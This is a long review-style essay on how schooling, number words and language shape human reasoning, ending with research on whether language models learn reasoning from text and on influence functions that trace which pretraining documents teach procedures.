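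These villagers differ from French speakers in much more than their number words, so Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with gestures they had invented. They lived among people who count and use money, but they did not reliably hold up the right number of fingers for sets larger than three, and they sometimes failed to match such sets. The study included only four such adults, but it suggests that living in a society that uses numbers is not enough to handle exact numbers above three if a person never learns counting words or signs.

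Number words are good evidence that some abstract thinking depends on a tool that culture supplies. People don't need school to acquire them, since many peoples without schools count well. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes Amazonian speakers who have begun to invent expressions for larger quantities and borrow Spanish numerals as economic pressures on them grow. The paper's subtitle calls the invented expressions "idiosyncratic and unconventional", so it may be harder to create a list that everyone shares than to invent individual expressions.

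Outsiders can also overlook number words that exist. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language, share a system of twenty, although earlier writers had claimed that their counting stopped at five or ten. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* points out that many picture puzzles in tests of fluid ability use a rule such as one, two, three, which may be less obvious to someone whose language has few number words.

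### Shapes, and same or different

Geometry seems to depend less on words. Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues (2006), in *Core knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*, showed Mundurukú adults and children 43 sets of six pictures. In each set, five pictures shared a property, such as parallel lines or a right angle, and the sixth did not. The Mundurukú found the odd picture about two thirds of the time, compared with the one time in six expected from guessing, and American children did about as well. Most of the Mundurukú could also use a simple map to find an object hidden in one of three containers.

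The pictures were as arbitrary as school test questions, so people with little or no schooling do not always reject decontextualised tasks. But the Mundurukú participants only had to see which picture looked wrong, not explain why or work out what followed from a premise. American adults also did better than Mundurukú adults, so schooling could still improve the skill.

Children can reason about relations before they start school. Medical Xpress' *Culture shapes how we learn to reason?* (2019) describes three experiments in which Alexandra Carstensen, Caren Walker and colleagues tested nearly 400 children aged 18 to 48 months in the United States and China. An experimenter showed each child that a toy played music when either identical or mismatched pairs of blocks touched it. The child then chose which of two new pairs would work. Because the blocks were new, a child could find the answer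 only by noticing whether the two blocks in a pair were the same or different.

The youngest children did about equally well in both countries. By age three, Chinese children were ahead because the American children had got worse. When children could choose between an answer based on a particular object and one based on a relation, American three-year-olds preferred the object and Chinese three-year-olds the relation. The American children later recovered, so they had probably not lost the ability. The researchers suggest that these children had learned to focus on objects for a time, perhaps because of their language or something else in their surroundings.

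This is a clear example of culture affecting when people use an ability they already have. The effect appeared before any of the children could have learned it at school. But they were growing up among adults who had been to school, so the study cannot show how toddlers reason in a society without schools.

### Five tasks, four groups of children

Until recently, psychologists knew very little about how children in societies with little or no schooling do on standard tests of executive function. Kroupin and colleagues found that only three of 26 earlier cross-cultural studies included places with limited schooling, and at least some people in those places had been to school. The researchers gave five common executive function tasks to 283 children, including some with no schooling.

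The Kunene region lies on the border of Namibia and Angola, and the two groups from there belong to the same closely related peoples, the Himba, Twa and Zemba. The Tsimane' children in Bolivia went to school, but they and their teachers usually had no common language. In the card task, which asks children to sort by colour and then by shape, nearly all British children switch by the age of five. The last column of the table shows how many children over ten still kept to the old rule:

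| Group | Schooling | Children | Average age | Over ten and did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Good | 76 | 7.7 | None |
| Kunene, schooled | Good | 70 | 11.7 | 1 of 41 (2%) |
| Tsimane' | Limited | 73 | 10.6 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| Kunene, unschooled | None | 64 | 9.7 | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Kroupin and colleagues counted a child's result only if the child had first sorted correctly by the original rule, which at least 90 per cent in each group did. This makes it unlikely that the children simply didn't know how to sort cards. The result resembles Cole and John Gay's earlier finding that 35 per cent of unschooled Kpelle adults did not sort a set of cards a second way.

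The paper states that the schooled Kunene children were 7.9 times less likely to switch than UK children, the Tsimane' 42.9 times and the unschooled Kunene children 61.4 times. These figures compare odds, not probabilities. If 99 in 100 UK children of some age switch, their odds of switching are 99 to 1. Dividing by 61.4 gives unschooled Kunene children of that age odds of about 1.6 to 1, so about 62 in 100 of them would switch.

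In the researchers' statistical model, each extra year of age multiplies the odds of switching by about 1.4. At that rate, an unschooled Kunene child would need to be about twelve years older than a UK child to have the same odds, and a schooled Kunene child about six. These figures are rough because the model assumes that children in every group improve at the same rate.

In another task, a hand game named after Luria, each child copied the experimenter's fist or open palm fifteen times, then had to make the opposite gesture fifteen times. Every child passed the copying stage. In the opposite-gesture stage, after adjusting for age and sex, UK children made about 1.6 more correct gestures than schooled Kunene children and 3.1 more than unschooled ones.

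When the researchers asked children to repeat a list of words in order, 27 of the 76 UK children remembered more than four words, compared with seven of the 207 others. People can hold roughly four words in mind without a strategy such as silently repeating the list. The researchers suggest that children may not develop such strategies at all without experiences like those school provides.

The published results for repeating a list backwards are less clear. All the UK children and 91 per cent of the schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words. The researchers write that 50 per cent of Tsimane' children and 22 per cent of unschooled Kunene children did not, but also that a large majority of children without good schooling failed. They report a very strong statistical difference between the two Kunene groups, which would be odd if 78 per cent of the unschooled children had succeeded,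 so 22 per cent is probably the share who succeeded.

In the last task, children named as many things of one kind, such as animals or foods, as they could in two minutes. UK children named 13 to 15 more than the other groups, though they may simply have known more words for such things.

Comparing the two Kunene groups is the best way to see the effect of school itself. (One of the paper's tables has its row labels in the wrong order, which makes unschooled children appear to do best, but the correct differences can be worked out from another table.) Schooled children did clearly better at switching rules, making opposite gestures and reversing a list. But they remembered only 0.14 more words in the forward task and named only 1.7 more items, and either difference could be due to chance. The Tsimane' children, whose schooling was poor, remembered slightly more words than the schooled Kunene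 children.

Going to school therefore cannot fully explain the UK children's large advantage in remembering and naming words. The advantage may come from growing up in what Kroupin and colleagues call a "schooled world", where parents have been to school and most jobs depend on what people learned there. It may also come from the kind of families who volunteer for research, since the UK children were visitors to a university science event.

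### Is it only familiarity with tests?

Each child sat alone with a stranger, in an empty classroom or a large tent, and followed instructions that had no obvious purpose. British children often do this sort of thing. In *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests do not validly measure executive function outside the West. They say the low scores only add to the evidence that unsuitable tasks fail to show what children can do.

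Tests can be misleading. Spector (2024), in *New Stanford initiative aims to close a culture gap*, describes preschoolers in rural Pakistan who refused to take instructions from a talking puppet, which American testers use to put children at ease. In another study, Japanese children waited three times longer for food than for gifts, while American children waited nearly four times longer for gifts than for food. Japanese families teach children to wait until everyone has been served, and American children are used to waiting for birthdays. Testing only with food would suggest that Japanese children had more self-control, and testing only with gifts would suggest the opposite.

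Kroupin and colleagues reply that children clearly understood some of the tasks, such as repeating a list in order, and the groups still differed greatly on them. They also argue that schooling is so unlike the way children learn in a herding village that it would be surprising if years of it changed only their comfort with tests.

They also ask readers to imagine a Himba psychologist who regards cattle-herding as a basic mental skill. Children in Boston cannot guide a small herd across a day's pasture, but they do much better when she designs a herding video game for them. The game makes the test fairer, but it still measures a skill that matters mainly to herders. Similarly, adapting a card-sorting task for Himba children would not show that sorting cards by arbitrary rules is a universal skill.

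In a later reply to critics, Kroupin and colleagues accept that researchers should translate instructions properly and use examples that people know, but they object to using only tasks that feel familiar. A Himba girl who herds animals now may go to school next year. A test that resembles herding is best for finding out how she manages her life now, but one that resembles school may be more useful for predicting how she will cope with lessons.

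The objection is stronger for the card-sorting task than for the lists. A child can sort the cards correctly by colour without understanding why a stranger now wants them sorted by shape. Jelena Obradović, one of the critics, had treated failure to switch in an earlier study as a sign that children had misunderstood the task. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the backward list, which the experimenters explained repeatedly, and weaker still for the forward list, which every child understood.

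### Hunger, genes and growing up

Poor nutrition, severe stress and trauma can also slow mental development, and genes could differ between groups. Kroupin and colleagues agree that these causes deserve study but doubt that they could explain the whole pattern. If the card task measured only brain development, about a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten would be behind British five-year-olds. But ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger children and gather food and firewood, work that few British five-year-olds could do.

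Genetics is an especially weak explanation for the difference between schooled and unschooled Kunene children, because the two groups come from closely related peoples. In the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function*, Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers, calls the region "a kind of natural experiment" because some communities have schools and others do not. It is a weaker experiment than the Norwegian school reform, though, because schools were not assigned to communities at random, and communities near a school may also have had more trade, better food or more contact with towns.

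Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the data and found that older children did better than younger ones on all five tasks, even among the unschooled, so scores can improve without school. Among children who went to school, those with higher scores also tended to do better in reading and mathematics, and many of these links remained after he adjusted for years of schooling. A test can therefore be useful for comparing children within a Himba village even if it is a poor way to compare them with children in Nottingham.

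Kroupin and colleagues think the link with school subjects supports their view, because both mathematics and the card task involve arbitrary rules and symbols. But *Measuring working memory in contexts of high adversity* found that in North Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo, scores for repeating digits were related both to schooling and to tasks that matter in local life. This suggests that such tests also measure something useful outside school.

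Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Adaptive habits* that fits much of this. When children's surroundings repeatedly require them to control their attention in some way, they form a habit of doing so. That kind of control then takes less effort, so they are more willing to use it again in similar situations. If this is right, there is no sharp line between having an ability and being inclined to use it, because being inclined to use an ability for years also makes it easier to use.

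### Market sums and school sums

If school mainly trained a general skill with numbers and symbols, pupils should be able to use it outside the classroom. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in Kolkata and Delhi in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets, and bought goods from them to see how the children calculated prices and change. Nearly all the children did complicated sums correctly at work. They also did well on problems about imaginary market sales, so they had not just memorised their usual prices.

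The same children had great difficulty with sums that were no harder but were set out as they would be at school. Children from nearby schools who had never sold anything did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The schoolchildren used slow written methods and could not combine different operations.

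A child could learn either skill without the other. One who sells onions at 30 rupees a kilo can price 1.4 kilos by taking 30 rupees for the kilo and adding 3 for each extra 100 grams, but may not recognise 30 × 1.4 as the same calculation. A pupil who has learned to multiply decimals on paper may not notice that pricing the onions requires multiplication. Both are doing arithmetic, but they have learned to do it from different cues.

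This is strong evidence that learning an abstract method at school does not automatically enable students to use it everywhere. The result may also reflect how these particular schools teach. According to the Deccan Herald, the researchers blame a "failure of the pedagogical practices" in primary schools, and better teaching might connect the two kinds of arithmetic.

The result may be compatible with the evidence that a year of school raises scores on pattern puzzles, which few schools teach, because those puzzles resemble schoolwork in some ways. In both, a pupil works alone, accepts arbitrary rules and looks for the answer that the tester has in mind. School may therefore improve performance on many kinds of test and still give little help with tasks outside them, such as those involving onions. This would fit the uneven gains in the Scottish study better than a rise in one all-purpose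 ability would.

### What needs school, and what needs only a hint

People don't need formal schooling to estimate large numbers, match objects that are in view, recognise geometric properties or notice whether two things are the same or different. Sustained attention probably doesn't depend on schooling either. *Sustained Attention Across Learning Ecologies* tested BaYaka children, whose families hunt and gather in the Republic of the Congo, and found that their attention was about as stable as that of neighbouring children who went to school. Flexible thinking may also develop without school. Kroupin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mostly unschooled Himba adults beat schooled Westerners at a flexibility test with less arbitrary rules.

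Unschooled adults reasoned well from unfamiliar premises once they heard that the premises came from a distant planet, which makes this kind of reasoning the best example of an ability that a hint can reveal. Kurvers's results suggest that the right hint may differ between people, and that some people also need practice in relating one spoken sentence to another.

People seem to need long practice, or a tool that someone else has to supply, to remember exact numbers above three or four, reverse a list of words, or do arithmetic quickly. They can get the practice outside school. Children learned difficult arithmetic by selling goods in markets, and people learned to count long before there were classrooms. But school is where most children now work on lists and sums purely as exercises.

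Rule switching in the card task is harder to classify, because the Kunene study didn't test whether a hint would help. An experimenter could tell the children that one trader wants the cards sorted by colour, and then that another trader has arrived who wants them sorted by shape. If the older unschooled children switched at once, they already had the ability but had seen no reason to use it. If they kept sorting by colour, the difference would look more like the one in the backward list, where repeated explanations were not enough.

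## From 2018: reasoning as an inherited practice

Most children now practise lists, sums and syllogisms at school, but somebody had to invent those exercises. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary critic Ian Watt argued that logic became possible because the Greeks adopted an alphabet. People without writing, they said, tend to adjust their memory of the past to fit the present. At the start of the twentieth century, the Gonja of northern Ghana told British officials that the founder of their state had seven sons, each of whom had ruled one of its seven divisions. Two divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said that the founder had five sons. Only someone with the officials' notes could see that the two versions conflicted. Goody and Watt thought that by comparing written statements, the Greeks learned to look for contradictions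 and to ask which statements follow from others.

Their emphasis on the alphabet has not lasted. Scholars in India and China developed theories of argument using other kinds of script, and Goody later gave the alphabet less weight. Literacy alone also seems not to be enough, since Vai readers reasoned from premises hardly more often than people who could not read. If writing matters, its effect probably depends on what people use it for.

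The historian Reviel Netz described one such use in *The Shaping of Deduction in Greek Mathematics* (1999). A Greek geometer drew a figure, put letters at its corners, and wrote about "the line AB", so that a reader could see which line he meant. He also wrote in fixed phrases. Netz found that between 100 and 200 words make up at least 95 per cent of most Greek mathematical texts. Because the same phrase always stood for the same relation, a reader could replace it with an equivalent one without thinking again about what it meant, and could check each step at a glance. This meant that even a long proof could convince readers. On Netz's account, this required a small, scattered group to agree on how to draw and write, but did not require people to become more logical.

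### Cognitive gadgets and the argument with a sceptic

Cecilia Heyes made a much broader claim in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). Most theories of cultural evolution explain how people inherit the contents of thought, such as recipes and beliefs. Heyes argues that people also inherit some of the mental processes that work on those contents. Her model is reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection has not had time to produce a brain system for reading. Yet literate adults read without effort, and written words activate much the same brain area in all of them. An ability can therefore be fast, automatic and found in a predictable part of the brain even though people learn it entirely from teaching.

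She argues that imitation, language and working out what other people think also develop in this way, from a few inborn tendencies, such as attending to faces and voices, and a powerful general capacity to learn. The comparison with reading shows that this is possible, but is weaker evidence that it happened. People have talked for far longer than they have written, so genes could have adapted to language. Logic is also not one of the book's main cases.

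Everyday life rarely calls for conclusions that hold without exception, so it is odd that people developed deduction. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes traces it to a kind of debate between two people, whom she calls Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then puts forward one step at a time. Skeptic may ask why a step follows or offer a counterexample, a situation in which the premises would be true and the conclusion false.

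The rules of this debate explain what is peculiar about deduction. Prover can be sure of winning only if no counterexample exists, so the conclusion has to follow necessarily. The steps have to be small, because Skeptic can challenge any that are unclear. Both players have to set aside what they believe, because Skeptic has granted the premises only for the sake of the debate. The man who would not tell Luria the colour of the bears did not accept this last rule.

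Greek philosophers held such debates in public, and Aristotle wrote a handbook for them, the *Topics*. Dutilh Novaes argues that people later internalised the exchange. Someone who writes a proof alone plays both parts, and the rules of proof serve the purpose that Skeptic once served.

Some experiments fit this account. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave university students a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Of the students who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of groups. The students had all spent years at school, though, so the result can't show whether people need to learn how to argue productively.

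In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning is an evolved ability whose main function is to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. If so, people should judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Mercier and his colleagues tested this in 2016 by showing people their own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the arguments. An evolved ability should also work without Western schooling, and Thomas Castelain, Mercier and others found that group discussion improved reasoning among K'iche' Maya in Guatemala, as it does among Western students.

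This is good evidence for an inborn talent for argument, but it is compatible with Dutilh Novaes's view, because deduction is a special kind of argument with strict rules. Luria's villagers argued readily with one another, but few followed the conventions of logic problems, which Scribner thought people learn at school. A hint can make those conventions clear, as the distant planet did, but it could not replace lettered diagrams or fixed phrases. The culture of proof therefore probably contributes more to long arguments than to short ones.

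### From people to language models

If people do some of their reasoning in writing, a machine trained on enough writing might learn to reason that way too. Researchers came to this idea from several directions. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn from other people and from their own experiments, began describing language models as a cultural technology. Rothschild started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1996 speculation that a mind with language may be so unlike one without it that we should not call both minds.

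Starting from Vygotsky, Wallis retells Luria's interview about the hammer, saw, log and hatchet, and argues that language models resemble the peasant more than the psychologist. The peasant hears "hammer" and thinks of building something, not of a category of tools. Wallis thinks models similarly continue familiar sequences of activity. He imagines a child who helps a bricklayer build towers, each made of three blocks with a pyramid on top. After fetching three blocks, the child may bring a pyramid without being asked. The bricklayer will assume the child knows they are building a tower, but the child may only remember what usually comes next.

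If this were the full explanation, models should fail as the villagers did, when a problem conflicts with how things usually go. Many of the models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested did make such mistakes, as with the soup that got colder, but the strongest models seldom did. Either sequences of activity can support more abstract reasoning than Wallis suggests, or the strongest models had also learned something else.

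### Why language might be the ingredient that matters

Rothschild's argument has four steps, and the first is that language models reason across domains. A domain is a subject such as physical objects, numbers or other people's goals, and general reasoning combines information from several of them. In August 2024, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. The answer is reasonable but not careful, since a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was.

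Rothschild argues that such a system must have learned more than grammar if it regularly gives useful answers, in reply to the possible objection that it has mastered only one domain, language. In Rothschild's example, a fluent idiot is asked why American states have different birds as mascots and says that birds build nests in many states, which is perfectly grammatical but useless as an answer.

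Rothschild next claims that AI systems without extensive training in language do not reason in this general way. Programs that play Go or video games at a high level need far more practice than a person does to learn each new game. No network had learned how objects, causes and people behave from video alone, and OpenAI's video generator Sora relied on a language model. He says a system without language training would prove him wrong if it could continue videos sensibly or learn new games as quickly as a person.

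His explanation is that language makes the problem small enough to solve. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits. Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, or 60,000 times as much. Most of the extra bits record details like the colour of the thief's coat, which seldom help predict what will happen next. A network trained on video has to learn which details matter, while one trained on text learns from people who have already left out most of the irrelevant ones. Language helps because it is compact and can also describe almost anything, whereas chess notation is compact but can describe only chess.

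Models start with much less built-in structure than a baby and read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Rothschild is therefore cautious about extending the argument from machines to people, and concludes only that learning a language could transform a mind and that its effect on human thought is a matter of degree.

The comparison between kinds of AI is the weakest part of the argument. Text and video training data differ in more than compactness. Books contain explanations, objections and worked solutions, which rarely appear in a recording of a street. Text-trained systems might benefit from a compact vocabulary or from the arguments people have written with it. Rothschild himself notes that a model does not learn language separately from the information it conveys, so his comparison cannot distinguish the two. He also described models as weak at careful logic and mathematics. They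 have since largely overcome this weakness, and have even proved long-standing conjectures, after training that went beyond predicting text.

Lupyan and colleagues put more weight on words themselves, which they see as ready-made abstractions that are easier to learn than to invent. They cite experiments in which people learned a new category faster when it had a name, or when its parts were easy to name. Interfering with people's use of language made it harder for them to learn rules and to attend to one property at a time. Some people who have lost language after a stroke have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. The card-sorting task also requires children to pick out one property and ignore the rest, so schooled children may rely partly on words to do it.

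These experiments show that words help people who already have a language, but not that the ability to pick out a property comes from words. Lupyan and colleagues suggest testing this more directly in machines by training some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then comparing them on the same problems.

### Whether people need language to think

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) presents the main evidence on the other side. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity during a similar but meaningless task, such as reading made-up words. These areas respond very little when the same person does arithmetic, solves problems in formal logic, holds information in mind or reads computer code, which other areas of the brain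 handle.

Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar, can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and solve logic problems. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but use language almost normally.

Other researchers have found a closer connection between language and reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with worse aphasia also tended to do worse on Raven's matrices and on a card-sorting test. Fedorenko and her co-authors expect some patients to have both impairments, because the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning and a stroke may damage both. A correlation among patients cannot rule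 out this explanation. One patient who reasons well with almost no language is better evidence that reasoning can continue without language. But unless someone tested that patient before the stroke, we cannot tell whether language used to make the reasoning easier.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the brain's language areas become active when people make sense of pictured events, although people can understand the pictures without them. That fits what the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024), that people don't need language to have thoughts but that it can enhance them. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes much further and argues that language creates thoughts and, like art, has no purpose. He bases this on linguistic theory and aesthetics, so he does not directly answer the evidence from patients.

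The dispute is harder to settle for children. Both sides cite deaf children whose parents do not sign and who may spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan and colleagues emphasise that they struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think. The two descriptions are compatible, and both fit the Nicaraguan adults without a sign language, who managed daily life but could not reliably represent exact numbers above three.

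Much of the disagreement is about two different questions: what people's brains do while they reason, and how they learned to reason that way. A person with aphasia may solve an equation without using the brain's language areas, but they learned algebra from people who talked and wrote. The evidence from Fedorenko and colleagues therefore counts against the idea that people reason in sentences, but it does little to show that people didn't learn some of their ways of reasoning through language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language is a powerful way to pass on cultural knowledge.

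Lupyan and colleagues make the same point about models. Networks develop specialised circuits for matching verbs to their subjects, and probably use quite different ones to diagnose a patient. But a model's skill at diagnosis is still connected to language, since the model learned it by reading. Even if language and thought are separate in the brain, a machine can learn to reason from text because text also records what people worked out, and often how they did it.

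### Models as a cultural technology

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, accept that language models learn from culture and compare them to print and libraries. They distinguish imitation, which spreads existing skills to new settings, from innovation, which produces new skills through contact with a changing world. Children imitate adults, sometimes copying steps that serve no purpose, but they also innovate by trying things out and changing their minds when the results surprise them. Yiu and her co-authors argue that nothing in a language model's training serves innovation.

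To test this, they gave people and models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the obvious companion to a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. As a test of imitation, they also asked which object goes best with a compass, and counted the ruler as correct. Forty-two children aged three to seven and thirty adults took part, and the models answered each problem six times with the options in different orders. These are the percentages correct, where guessing would give 33:

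| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object could replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

All the models did worse than the children at replacing the tool, and text-davinci-003 did far worse than guessing because it tended to choose the object that usually goes with the missing one. But the models differed widely. GPT-4's score was much closer to the children's than to that of text-davinci-003, a slightly older model from the same company. The results therefore show what models could do in 2023, but are poor evidence of a fixed limit on learning from text. GPT-4 had also learned from images and human ratings, so Yiu and colleagues could not say what had improved it.

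The test has the same weakness as Luria's question about cotton in England, because a correct answer may come from knowledge instead of reasoning. Many people have written about drawing circles by tracing cups. A second experiment tried to avoid this problem by using an invented machine that lights up when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT, and the models did not find the rule. Some models still cited the researchers' own published articles on the machine as a source for their answers.

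Yiu and colleagues suggest that if a model trained only on text can do something, imitation is enough to acquire that skill, and if it cannot, the skill may require contact with the world. This is a sensible way to sort skills, but it cannot also show that models never innovate. By this rule, if a model found a tool nobody had ever used, that would only show that imitation is enough to find new tools.

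Farrell and colleagues extended the comparison to markets and governments. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can use it without knowing any of them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application likewise draws on thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues argue that making models larger will not turn them into intelligent agents. But they accept that an artificial system could in principle learn about the world as people do, and that models might find patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see.

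In the 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain why they expect models to handle new situations badly. They describe a model as a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a complicated thing and drops the rest. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago made one when they sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. A model optimized for the best average performance will make more errors in rare cases in exchange for fewer in common ones, and its output may not show that a case is rare.

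Shalizi is blunter on his blog. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he says models are not reasoning systems at all and that fearing them makes as much sense as fearing a card catalogue. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols, habits and chains of reasoning. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it easily. Shalizi thinks models have absorbed nearly all of our formulas and templates, and so offer people intellect but no intelligence.

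### Learning from culture and going beyond it

Arguments of this kind often conflate two claims. The first is that models got their ways of reasoning from human culture, and the second is that they can therefore only pass on what culture already contains. Hila (2024) makes a version of the second claim in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that models reliably transmit information that people have already justified.

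A person who learns a method from others can use it to solve problems that no one has solved before. For example, a ten-year-old girl learns long multiplication from a teacher, who learned it from another teacher. There are about 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so if she picks a pair at random, it is very unlikely that anyone has multiplied them before. If she works carefully, she will still get the right answer.

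That novelty is modest, but people also use inherited methods to make discoveries. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a textbook that listed thousands of known results with little explanation, and he went on to discover many new ones. People who learn from their culture can also add to it, as they did with number words and lettered diagrams.

Gopnik and her colleagues would reply that people don't only inherit reasoning, but also look at the world, act on it and correct their mistakes. This is true, so schooled people don't prove that models can do the same, though they are still a counterexample to the inference. But the reply also moves the argument away from inheritance. A model would be limited by the lack of some other ability, and critics need to show that it lacks this ability and cannot acquire it.

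Lack of contact with the world may well be what keeps language models from discovering how an unfamiliar machine works, but checking a proof takes no experiment. Yiu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning comes closer to seeking the truth than predicting text does, although the systems they tried in 2023 were very limited. They mainly criticize training on text prediction, and developers can add other kinds of training.

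Hila's point is about justification, which is also separate from novelty. Even if a model cannot justify its answer, the answer may be new, and someone else can check whether it is right.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument about rare cases is the most substantial of these, but it depends on whether whole arguments have to be common or only their steps. A new proof is a sequence of sentences that nobody has written before, yet each step may be ordinary. Greek geometers proved new theorems with a couple of hundred words and a stock of fixed phrases. A model that had learned only formulas and templates might do the same if it could put them together in the right order.

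Shalizi tells a story that illustrates this, though he uses it to make a different point. In January 1956, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote the program's parts on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person followed the instructions on one card when called on. Together they proved the theorems without looking up a proof, and nobody had to understand a whole one.

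The rules on those cards were exact, but each step a language model takes is only probably right, so a longer chain of steps is more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, a 100-step proof has only about a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that newer models partly overcome this by imitating a person thinking out loud, then testing the result and trying again. They consider this a real form of reasoning, but one that is brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

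Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Ten independent attempts at that 100-step proof would include a correct one about 99 per cent of the time, and a perfect checker would find it. Without a checker, the model would have no way to choose among the ten. In the debates that Dutilh Novaes describes, Skeptic does the checking, and a teacher does it for a pupil. A model that has only learned to predict text has to rely on whatever habits of checking it learned from that text.

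## From 2022: training data that teaches models to reason

The surest way to find out what a model learned from a document is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two versions. This requires repeating all of pretraining for each document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

Suppose a model consists of one number, and training sets it to the average of four examples, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is 5. An influence function estimates how that number would change without the 8. The 8 pulls the number up with a strength of 3, its distance above the average. Since it is one of four examples, the function estimates that removing it would lower the number by 3/4. The true change is 1, since the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The estimate has the right direction but is too small. With a thousand examples, it would be too small by only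 a tenth of one per cent.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but the calculation has the same parts:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's numbers and L(x, θ) for its error on document x. ∇L measures how that error changes as each number rises (−3 in the example, because the error falls). H measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the numbers in place (1 in the example). Together, ∇L and H give the change in the model if the document were given slightly more weight. ∇f converts that change into a change in the log-probability of a particular answer. A document with a high score made the answer more likely. Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large model, so the scores depend on several approximations.

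### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They sampled 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data, containing 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each model, they scored every document's influence on 40 factual answers, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 worked answers to simple mathematical problems. These problems involved calculating expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving an equation for x.

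They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. For factual questions, they found the answer in at least one of those documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, even though they also counted answers whose steps were spread over several documents. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found intermediate steps elsewhere in the sample, but in documents that had little influence.

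The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with other slope problems that had different numbers, while most documents that helped with one fact did not help with another. For all twenty slope problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in code. The pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning.

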